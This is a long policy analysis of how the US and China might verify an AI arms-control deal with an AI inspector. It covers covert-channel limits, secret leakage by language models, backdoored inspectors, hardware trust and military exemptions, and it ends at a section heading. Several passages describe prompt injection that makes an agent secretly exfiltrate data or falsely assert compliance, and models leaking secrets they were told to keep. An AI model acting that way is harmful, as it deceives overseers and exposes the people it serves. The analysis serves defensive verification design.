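Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

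The published terms of the dialogue do not include inspection, and neither does Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, though officials may have discussed it privately. Under the September terms, each government would apparently decide for itself what to report. An AI inspector that accounts for chip-hours would be little help with the Shenzhen agreement, because computing records rarely show whether an officer approved a strike.

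Asia Society expects the dialogue to produce a looser arrangement than a single arms-control treaty, with technical exchanges between expert bodies, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It expects the two governments to spend at least one or two years building it. Cybersecurity and the misuse of biology are the most likely starting points.

According to the same analysis, even if both leaders wanted inspection, each government would still lack an agency with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI can test American models only under voluntary agreements and cannot control their release. Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority either. It is therefore unclear who in either capital could certify an AI inspector.

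Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. Those tests show that a security agency can examine a commercial model without exposing its secrets to the developer. But the developer was American and cooperative, and the agency was looking for dangerous knowledge, not for a backdoor hidden by a rival.

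### Trade conflict or settled doctrine?

These disputes may be more about trade than security. China summoned Nvidia two weeks after the United States lifted its block on H20 sales. Nvidia had been selling the chip in China since early 2024, so a regulator worried only about backdoors could have acted much sooner. A public warning about American chips also helped Chinese chipmakers.

China's later purchases fit this explanation. By November 2026, China could buy the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip, under license. Bessent told CNBC there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators saw the AI talks as part of the same competition. They argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten its controls further. The United States did tighten limits on chip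 exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

Commercial and political motives are visible in Washington too. The House chairs who warned against Chinese models also wanted the United States to build up its own open models, and the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for what the company had said.

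If trade is the main cause, both governments' positions are negotiable. China might accept inspection in return for easier access to chips, much as Iran accepted inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Stanciuc describes chip export controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. But the American side excluded them from the September talks, and so could not offer its most obvious concession.

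Trade only partly explains these decisions. China published its principles on AI and sovereignty nearly two years before it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. The United States had little commercial reason to ban Kaspersky, and competition with China cannot explain why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, an American developer. In all three cases, officials acted mainly on what an outsider could do, without waiting for proof that it had done so. Security agencies would probably judge an AI inspector by the same standard, even during a trade truce.

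Trade probably explains the timing of these complaints better than the fear behind them. Better trade relations could persuade leaders to consider an inspector, but their security agencies would still want to examine it. As of December 2026, both governments would almost certainly reject an inspector that the other had supplied and could update on its own. They might consider one that they could study fully before it entered a data center, that ran outside military systems and that the other side accepted on the same terms.

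The two governments would also object to different parts of an inspection system. China's stated policy allows for an international body, but its regulators distrust American hardware. The United States rejects international control of AI, yet its president has proposed using an AI system to verify a treaty. A two-country arrangement in which each host supplies its own chips would suit both better than a UN agency with American equipment.

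## Can an AI inspector be made to report compliance and nothing else?

Arms-control engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s with nuclear weapons. Inspectors wanted to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a warhead, but a detailed measurement would have revealed the warhead's design. The engineers developed the information barrier, which keeps the full measurement inside a sealed case and shows only pass or fail. An AI inspector would be a much more complicated information barrier that reads code and logs instead of radiation.

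### Red and green lights

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could check plutonium from dismantled warheads. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries without nuclear weapons, so neither government could let them learn anything about a weapon's design.

The equipment measured the container with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. A computer inside the case compared the results with agreed limits to check whether plutonium was present, whether its isotope mix was typical of weapons, and whether there was more than a set amount. The inspector saw a green or red light for each question, and a safety circuit cut the power if anyone opened the case during a measurement. The initiative ended in 2002 without any inspections, but Russian engineers completed a working device and demonstrated it to American visitors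 in 2009.

The hardest question was who could handle the device. If the inspectors supplied it, the host would fear a hidden transmitter and could not let the device leave once it had measured a weapon part. The inspectors would fear that a device supplied by the host would show a green light whatever was in the container. The host needed time alone with the device to certify it, and the inspectors needed the same to authenticate it, but neither side could safely allow the other that time.

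Engineers found partial remedies. Inspectors could test the device on unclassified plutonium with all the data on display. The host could also supply several identical units and let the inspectors pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle.

These remedies depend on simple equipment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes two American devices, CIVET and TRIS, that used very simple hardware or did a very simple task so that both sides could examine them. It also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

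Even a pass-or-fail light can reveal more than compliance if inspectors can change the test. If they could adjust the limit on the amount of plutonium, ten measurements would locate the true amount to within a thousandth of the possible range, because each result halves the remaining range. The parties therefore had to fix the limits in advance.

### How much a verdict can carry

A pass-or-fail report carries at most one bit of information, so weekly reports carry at most 52 bits a year. An honest inspector would usually reveal much less. If each week has a 1 percent chance of a fail, the verdicts carry about 4 bits a year on average, because everyone expects a pass.

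The host still has to plan for the maximum amount of information the verdicts could carry, because the other side might have designed the inspector to use them as a code. Every additional choice in the output raises that maximum.

| Output | Most bits per report | Most bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pass or fail | 1 | 52 |
| Weekly choice of four answers | 2 | 104 |
| Weekly pass or fail, plus an alarm that can sound in any one hour of the week | 8.4 | About 440 |
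| Weekly pass or fail, sent at any second within an agreed hour | 12.8 | About 670 |
| Weekly pass or fail, with a 100-word explanation | About 600 | About 31,000 |
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day | 1 | 365,000 |

The figure for explanations assumes about one bit per letter, close to Claude Shannon's estimate for ordinary English. Text that did not have to read naturally could carry more per letter.

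Nobody could steal a large model through these outputs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 22 million years to send even at 1,000 pass-or-fail answers a day. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about six hours at that rate, or almost five years at one answer a week, but a single explanation could contain two such keys. Some secrets, such as whether a cluster has just switched to military work, could be revealed by a single pass-or-fail answer.

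Negotiators could remove most of these openings by fixing the questions and the reporting time in the agreement. The inspector could also run many checks and combine them into one verdict, which would still carry one bit of information. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of recorded work all comply with the rules, the verifying party can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the work broke them. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, 1 percent of a year's computation is about an eighth of the threshold.

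False alarms need a limit too. A hostile device can leak a bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, so *A system overview* proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. If the inspector could fail to confirm compliance at most twice a year, its weekly verdicts could form only 1,379 patterns, which can carry about 10 bits a year instead of 52. Under Daley's agreement, however, each failure could lead to managed access, and the people who came would see much more than a verdict reveals.

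The inspectors demonstrated so far report more than compliance. Hausenloy and Li built one from a Claude model that read data such as chips' power use, memory use and temperature. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, it judged whether the chips were training a model or answering requests, and how large the model was. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it based the verdict on. A confidence level given as a whole percentage would alone add almost 7 bits of information to the report.

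These limits cover only the official output. Computers also give off radio signals and send small disturbances down their power lines, and a hostile device could use either to transmit data. For the host's own servers, *A system overview* describes holding such leaks below some kilobits per second as much more achievable than eliminating them. A leak of one kilobit per second would total about 4 gigabytes a year. That might be tolerable when the concern is hidden work by the host, but not in the room where the verifying party's machines read secrets, because even a few bits could matter there. But the room might hold only three racks of equipment, so the host could guard it far more closely than a whole data center.

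### Secrets in a model's writing

An inspector that explains its verdict could also leak secrets even if nobody designed it to. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. A second model, usually a copy of the writer, saw two stories and had to choose the one whose writer had been given a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

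None of the stories contained the secret word, but the guesser still chose correctly 79 percent of the time for the leakiest of the seven models. When told to avoid every theme connected with the word, most of the models wrote conspicuously about something else. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was then right only 9 percent of the time, so reversing its answers would have given the correct word 91 percent of the time.

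Short jokes showed no leak, largely because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was. Of the five models that wrote five-paragraph essays, only one clearly leaked the secret. Small models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed little or no leakage in their stories, while a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family reached 84 percent. A smaller inspector with a rigid output format would therefore probably be safer, but it might be worse at recognizing a disguised training run.

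Choosing between two stories is easier than discovering a secret. When Holtzman and West gave a model up to 20 guesses at the secret word, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in one of 30 with GPT-5.4.

Models can also leak numbers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models random numbers to keep secret while answering ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight refused every direct request for the secret, but in a test of two of the models, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret from the ordinary answers alone. They also recovered 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

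More capable models tended to leak more. Claude Opus 4.6 also leaked more under a long confidentiality policy than under a one-line instruction. The researchers guessed individual digits of the secret correctly 64 percent of the time under the long policy, and no better than chance under the short instruction. These are best-case results for an attacker who knew how long the secret was and could collect many answers. Even so, they suggest that a worried government's ordinary reaction, adding more detailed secrecy instructions, could make an inspector less safe.

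Both experiments depended on free text, which a pass-or-fail report does not contain. A secret could still influence the verdict if, for instance, an inspector were slightly more likely to answer "cannot confirm" after seeing military work, but the leak could not exceed the limits in the table.

The verifying party will want more than one word when the inspector reports a violation. The inspector could identify the suspicious record by number and leave the explanation for managed access. A number that picks out one record in a million carries 20 bits, much less than a paragraph of explanation would.

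A model may also break a secrecy rule, so the host should give the inspector no outside connection that it could misuse. Another safeguard is to record everything that leaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases private data only after a log has recorded its exact contents, its recipient and the reason. Users can read the log later, and logging slowed a set of agent tasks by only about 0.4 percent. In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret, and the agent's final answer did not mention it. The log showed the leak, but only after the secret had been sent.

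A host state would therefore want to read each report before it left. The system built by Shiina and colleagues also trusts the chipmakers, does not protect against leaks through timing, and assumes that the company running the service will not smuggle data out in code. This may be reasonable when that company values its customers, but a rival intelligence service would try to exploit all three weaknesses.

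### Who builds, examines, runs and erases the model?

The two governments could start with a model whose parameters they can both download, agree on any further training and then freeze it. Each would keep a hash of the frozen file, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They could then use the hash to check that the data center was running the agreed version.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for private audits by AI, shows how the sessions might work. Its AI auditor runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that isolates the program and can prove which code is running. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, and its working memory lasts for a single session. All parties can read its source code, but that would not rule out a backdoor in the model's parameters.

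After each session, the host would want proof that the inspector had kept nothing. The simplest rule would be that no storage device leaves the building. If equipment had to leave, the host could fill the equipment's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it back, which would show that there was no room for anything else. According to *A system overview*, this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. The method is meant for checking the host's machines, but it could also be used to check the inspector's. Whether flash memory could hide spare capacity is still an open question.

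The verifying party would prefer to keep the evidence, since better software might later detect cheating that the inspector missed. As a compromise, the host could store the records while the verifying party keeps only their hashes. If the host later changed a record, it would no longer match its hash.

The inspector could run on a machine that both governments trust. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a jointly verified data center for this purpose. It concludes that existing hardware is enough to check some agreements, but others would need major investment in new equipment. MIRI suggests running only code that both sides have approved, inside secure enclaves. This could stop a host from submitting a weaker model for evaluation than the one it uses, but MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

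Using shared hardware also requires trusting its manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant current chip for this kind of check, because its secure enclave is on the AI chip itself. Drawing on work by RAND, the paper explains that the chip proves what it is running by using secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into it. Beijing would therefore have to trust keys installed by an American company, which looks unlikely after the dispute over the H20.

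*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that each side trust only its own chips, rather than trying to agree on chips that both trust. In this design, a glass splitter copies the traffic on the data center's cables to simple devices, which send out only hashes. The verifying party later picks some hashes at random, and the host brings the matching records into a sealed room inside the data center.

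At least three small clusters in that room examine the same records. The host, the verifying party and a third party each trust a different one. Each cluster reruns the sampled work and checks whether it followed the rules. A report leaves the room only if their results agree.

The host's own equipment forwards the report, which removes any signal hidden in the report's timing or in the light that carries it. Another splitter sends a copy back to the verifying party's machine, which can confirm that the host changed nothing. Both sides would need to examine only simple parts such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A splitter is little more than fused glass, which either side could check under a microscope.

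| | Shared hardware | Separate hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The same chips and their keys | Glass splitters, one-way links and the sealed room |
| Effect of one hidden chip flaw | Could leak secrets or fake a pass | The other clusters should catch it |
| Main practical problem | Proving that a complex chip is safe | Guarding three clusters and settling their disagreements |

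The separate design gives the host strong protection, because the host sees every report before it leaves and can hold back anything suspicious. It protects the verifying party less well, because a host that expected a "fail" result could make its own cluster disagree and turn the violation into a technical dispute. The third cluster would help show which cluster disagreed with the other two, but only if both governments trusted the third party.

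Separate chips also do not prevent a false pass if all three clusters run the same inspector, because a backdoor in that model would affect all three. If each party brings its own model, the backdoor would have to be in all of them, but the models will sometimes classify an ambiguous job differently. Even if they agreed 99.9 percent of the time, 1,000 checks a day would produce about one dispute. One solution would be to use ordinary software for routine chip accounting and the AI inspector only for the few cases that need judgment.

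Comparing clusters requires the same calculation to give the same result on different chips, but small rounding differences usually prevent this. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced models' calculations exactly in software, including the rounding, for several kinds of Nvidia chip. An agreement with China would probably require the same for Chinese chips.

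### Replacing the inspector with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the host show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the method to training language models. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a kind of digital seal that it cannot later change. An auditor can then confirm a claim about the model's performance without learning anything more about its parameters. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a similar system for tracking warheads.

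Harack writes in Lawfare that such techniques might let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. They would also be harder to fool than an AI inspector. The host writes much of what an inspector reads, and *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that hidden instructions in such material can make a model falsely assert compliance. A model's answers can also vary between attempts. Checking a proof, by contrast, is a fixed calculation, and a host has almost no chance of passing it with a false statement.

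Proofs are still slow. *A system overview* cites a test in which one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). At that speed, 300 checks would take one chip about 67 hours, and frontier models are much larger. More chips would partly solve this problem. Many current methods also require the host to reveal the model's architecture, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

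There is also a theoretical limit when a check depends on something outside the calculation, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every test. A buyer cannot tell whether the company invented the results without repeating at least one test, which requires submitting the molecule and so reveals it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this problem for every check of this kind, even if the buyer spends much longer on the check than the original calculation took.

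This limit does not apply to adding up chip-hours from existing records, which is an ordinary calculation. It also does not apply to a verdict from a fixed AI model, though proving that verdict would take a lot of computation. It does apply if the inspector has to consult a human expert or take a new measurement of the hardware. The expert or measuring device could then sign each answer, and the host could prove that it held the right signed answers without revealing them. But this would reveal the questions to the signer, and both governments would have to trust the signer.

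A proof also doesn't cover records the host left out. It can show that the declared jobs stayed below the threshold, but the verifying party still needs the chip inventory and outside monitoring to know the declaration was complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* likewise does not cover undeclared computing.

### What nobody has tested against a state

Daley cites what may be the most directly relevant experiment, which measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it a useful method but does not treat it as evidence that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

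Finding no leak in a test is also weaker than proving that none exists. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Once someone finds an input that makes a model reveal a secret, anyone can check it, but a certificate has to cover every input the agreement allows. A pass-or-fail output makes certification easier because it limits the damage from untested inputs.

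Pilot systems now exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the company's ongoing trial of network monitoring combined with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's checks, and publishes both failures and successes. These are the firms' own accounts, but independent control of the tests should make the results more credible.

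A state has some means that even a good test team lacks. Researchers have shown that someone with access to a chip factory could plant a hidden flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry. According to *A system overview*, such a flaw is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Separate chips reduce this danger, but nobody has yet tested the complete design against such an attacker. The design's unsolved problems include how to install the three clusters, how to power them without creating a path for leaks, and how to raise an alarm that a hostile state could not block.

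The separate-chip design is also harder to apply to training, which is a serious gap for an agreement about training runs. The design works most easily when a model is answering requests, because a few hundred chips can form a closed group with little traffic in or out. During training, far more data moves among the chips, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or monitor very fast internal links. Engineers do not yet know whether they can do that cheaply and at scale.

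Most of the published work also comes from the United States and Europe. Cankaya found that mainland China had essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an inspector that only foreign experts had tried to break, so Chinese specialists would need time to build and attack their own versions.

Daley recommends joint testing before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of seismologists and other scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests adopted many of their ideas. Their work took two decades, which is too long for AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Joint tests would find ordinary mistakes and give each side experience with the equipment. But a government that knew how to defeat an inspector would have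 good reason to keep its best attack secret, so even a long series of tests that found no problems could not rule out such an attack.

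## Can military and intelligence computing be kept out of inspection?

Even if an inspector passed every test, a government would not want it on a cluster used to sort intercepted messages or plan military operations. The United States and China would probably each insist on a national-security exclusion, a clause that lets a state exempt chosen sites or activities from inspection. But Daley's agreement is meant to alert each government to the other's large training runs, and an exempt cluster would be the obvious place to hide one.

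The agreement would allow either country to build military AI. A defense ministry could train a model of any size if it declared the training run and accepted monitoring. Much classified computing consists of using existing models, which the agreement does not restrict. The difficulty is letting a government hide how it uses its models without also letting it hide a training run.

### Why missiles were easier

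The US–Soviet nuclear weapons treaties could not exempt the armed forces, because the treaties limited military weapons. Inspectors mostly had to count and measure those weapons, as Baker notes. Inspectors who count chips also have to find out what the chips are doing because a chip, unlike a missile, can switch between uses. The same chip can process satellite images in the morning and help train a model in the afternoon.

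Spies, soldiers and ordinary customers also increasingly depend on the same technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the chips that US spy agencies need to make full use of the latest AI models. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, adds that the agencies were relying on Anthropic models that the government had blacklisted. According to the trade-press article *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*, the newest version of ChatGPT reportedly needs the same Nvidia Grace Blackwell hardware as the agencies.

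Cloud companies also serve both military and civilian customers. Since 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon contract for computing at every level of classification. The most secret work runs in separate facilities, but Amazon's GovCloud regions serve defense agencies alongside civilian agencies and private contractors. China encourages similar sharing under its military-civil fusion policy. In 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that reportedly uses models from DeepSeek, a company better known for its public chatbot.

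If a company trains a model in an inspected data center and an intelligence agency copies it to a classified one, inspectors can check the training without access to the classified one. This may not last. Verity News' *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reports that the Pentagon wants models trained on secret material, although it will first evaluate models trained on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. One worry is that a model trained on secrets could reveal them to the wrong department within the Pentagon. Officials who worry about that are unlikely to want a rival country's inspector to examine the training.

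### What the nuclear powers keep from the IAEA

The main precedent for a national-security exclusion is the US agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of their nuclear material, but places no such duty on the five nuclear powers it recognizes. The United States volunteered to open its nuclear facilities to inspection, except those associated with activities of direct national-security significance. The US government decides which facilities to exclude, and it can remove a facility from the list of those the IAEA may inspect. China's agreement, in force since 1989, covers only facilities China chooses to list.

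These exclusions have caused little trouble because the inspections were never meant to limit American or Chinese weapons. The United States made its offer largely to reassure other countries that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. But under Daley's agreement, each government would depend on inspection to learn of the other's large runs. The American wording would let a host exclude anything it considered directly significant to national security, and a government could claim that about almost any frontier model. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits.

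The IAEA's rules for countries without nuclear weapons contain a more useful precedent. Such a country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, chiefly as submarine fuel. The agency does not inspect the material during that use, but the country must keep it informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The rule went unused for decades before Australia and Brazil began discussing with the agency how it would apply to their planned submarines. An AI agreement could similarly require a count of military chips but exempt their computations from inspection.

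### Full exclusion

If military sites were fully exempt, the verifying government might know from satellites and chip sales that the sites existed, but not what they were doing. The sites could also be very large. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a unified national project could bring forward a training run of 3 × 10^29 operations from the end of the decade to the end of 2027. That is 3,000 times the reference case's threshold of 10^26 operations.

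A host could also move a company's training run into an exempt site by giving the company a defense contract. Full exclusion would therefore limit Daley's rule to civilian training, and neither government would get the warning it had joined to receive.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, managed access lets a host cover equipment and remove papers. In a data center, it would let the host withhold the code and data of classified jobs while still showing inspectors its chip counts, power use and network traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes random checks of recorded work, and managed access could work with these. If a tenth of the work were classified, a sample of 300 records would include about 30 classified ones, which the host would want to withhold.

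The verifying government could accept this only if the withheld work was too small to add up to a prohibited run. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, a tenth of a year's work is about 88 million chip-hours, and a run at the threshold needs only 69 million. The host would have to keep the withheld share below 7.9 percent. The 69 million chip-hour limit would have to cover all the host's clusters together, so a country with ten clusters of this size could withhold less than 1 percent of their work.

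### A capped and counted allowance

A capped allowance would let each government keep a fixed amount of computing private. Inspectors would count the exempt chips and make sure no more arrived, but would never see what the chips were doing.

The illustrative figures below use the threshold from the earlier example and the same chip, which is about as fast as an Nvidia H100. One chip running all year provides 8,760 chip-hours, so about 7,900 chips could complete a prohibited run within a year.

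| Exempt chips | Chip-hours per year | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 million | 7.9 years |
| 2,000 | 18 million | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 44 million | 19 months |
| 7,900 | 69 million | 1 year |
| 20,000 | 175 million | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 876 million | 29 days |

The cap would have to be well below 7,900. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes that a cheat could train faster by using less precise arithmetic and running the chips at 50 percent of their top speed instead of 40. On those assumptions, about 3,200 H100s could complete the run in a year. A cap of 2,000 would lengthen the run to 19 months, though any unconfirmed chip-hours at civilian sites would shorten that.

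The cap should limit computing power rather than the number of chips, because newer chips do more work. The two governments would also have to keep lowering it. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years 2,000 chips could produce a model that would have taken 18,000 at the start.

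Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably not accept such a small allowance. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000. At that price, the $9 billion American package would buy 288,000 of them, which could complete a prohibited run in ten days. The package also pays for infrastructure, but even a tenth of the money would buy more than three times the 7,900 chips in the example. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would raise the limit to 79,000 chips but would give less warning.

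A more promising way to allow more chips is to make them unsuitable for large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting chips in groups (of 128, for example), with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. A single group would take about 62 years to reach the threshold in the example.

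Inspectors would have to examine the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need to see any code, which makes the method unusually suitable for a classified site. Its main weakness is that researchers may find better ways to train over slow links. Another weakness is that some training methods spend much of their computation generating practice answers, which looks like ordinary use of a model.

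### Separate sites

Governments could also keep military work out of the data centers that inspectors examine. An inspector could then read job logs at a civilian site without learning about defense customers. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, set a precedent by barring long-range missiles from space-launch sites.

New training clusters would be fairly easy to separate because, as IFP's *Special Compute Zones* points out, developers can build them wherever enough power is available. The US government's AI Action Plan also calls for high-security data centers for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025).

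But other American plans would bring AI data centers closer to sensitive sites. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* notes that the Department of Energy considers Oak Ridge, Tennessee, an important location for new AI data centers. Oak Ridge has a plant that makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. The U.S. government would be much more reluctant to let Chinese technicians service an inspector there than at an isolated commercial site.

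Separation would also make it harder for the armed forces to borrow commercial clusters in a crisis. It protects military secrets at civilian sites but gives the verifying government no assurance about military sites, so it would have to be combined with another measure. For the reference case, the most workable arrangement is probably to put classified work at separate sites, count every chip there, and allow fast connections only among a capped number of those chips. Each government would then know how much computing the other had set aside for secret work, which is itself sensitive, but not what the work was.

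### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft does not exempt military data centers. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and governments would register the location, number and type of its chips. Sites important to national security could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Its commentary acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but says it is still necessary to verify that they are not doing dangerous AI work. If the available methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

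The draft's low threshold leaves almost no room for an exempt allowance. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which about 32 H100s could reach in a year. The largest Grace Blackwell server has 72 AI chips. Even if each were no faster than an H100, the server could complete a prohibited run in just over five months.

Military training runs well below the banned size would also face close scrutiny. Any run above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The operator would also have to give the agreement's technical body access to all the training code and data. The draft requires supervision, access logs and protection against copying, and its commentary lists classified data among the material to protect. But if the Pentagon trained a model of this size on classified data, it would still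 have to show the data to international staff and get a Chinese inspector's written approval.

The technical body would also have to pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. The United States would therefore learn whatever monitors found out about a Chinese military cluster, and China would learn whatever they found out about an American one. An AI inspector that reported only a verdict would help, because the technical body would have much less to pass on.

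Both governments would still be able to protect their military sites. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but the executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus. Either could block a visit to its own territory, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In practice, this would give them something close to a national-security exclusion that other countries would lack. According to the commentary, different rules for different facilities could weaken the agreement if countries considered them unfair.

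### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like Plan A will happen, according to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

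In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two countries would move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centers that the other side could audit. His summary makes no exception for military chips. Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips would be found. It assumes that the rest could go to a secret military project, which it estimates would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. An exempt military cluster with another 1.5 percent of the chips would double the uninspected computing and shorten that time.

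Plan A also treats training models differently from using them. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier training centers would publish their methods, while data centers that serve customers would remain private. An intelligence agency that only used existing models would seem to fit the private category, but a military that trained models in secret would not.

But that privacy might be limited. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that the plan would let governments read most AI use through taps on optical cables. The plan would guarantee only 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide for AI use that left no stored record, and only for less capable models. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger share of such use. This suggests the plan could accommodate a military allowance, but the governments would have to ensure that the exempt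 chips were not training models.

A defense ministry would probably object even more to the plan's method of enforcement. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or the two could build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An army that depended on those data centers could lose them at the start of a war. Governments would therefore want to exempt military chips from the kill switches, but those chips would then survive the collapse and give their owner a head start in any new race.

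## Why might AI developers refuse, and how strong is their case?

Private companies do most frontier training, so even an inspector with no access to military chips would read business secrets. Companies can lobby against a treaty, though they cannot veto it, and their engineers would have to help install the inspector.

### What a developer could lose

A developer's most valuable file is usually the weights of its best model, the parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The data center holds other secrets, which lose their value at different rates. The estimates in this table are rough.

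| What the developer could lose | How long it stays valuable | Would an inspector need it under Daley's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Months, until better models appear | Only inside the building, to rerun sampled work |
| Training methods | Months for most, years for a few | Yes, enough to recognize training |
| Training data | Often years | Only inside the building, to rerun sampled work |
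| Customer information | Years | No |
| Unreleased plans | Months, until launch | In part, because the developer declares large runs |

Model weights lose value quickly because newer models soon surpass them. According to IFP, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a model stolen today would be competing in 14 months with models that can handle tasks four times as long. A training method keeps its value until competitors discover it themselves or hire someone who knows it. Stolen hospital records could still embarrass patients many years later.

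Some short-lived secrets have lasting effects if they leak. If a rival learns a few months early how to use AI to speed up AI research, it can use those months to make discoveries of its own.

Daley's rule requires information about chip use and code, which developers guard closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

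### How chemical and drug companies responded

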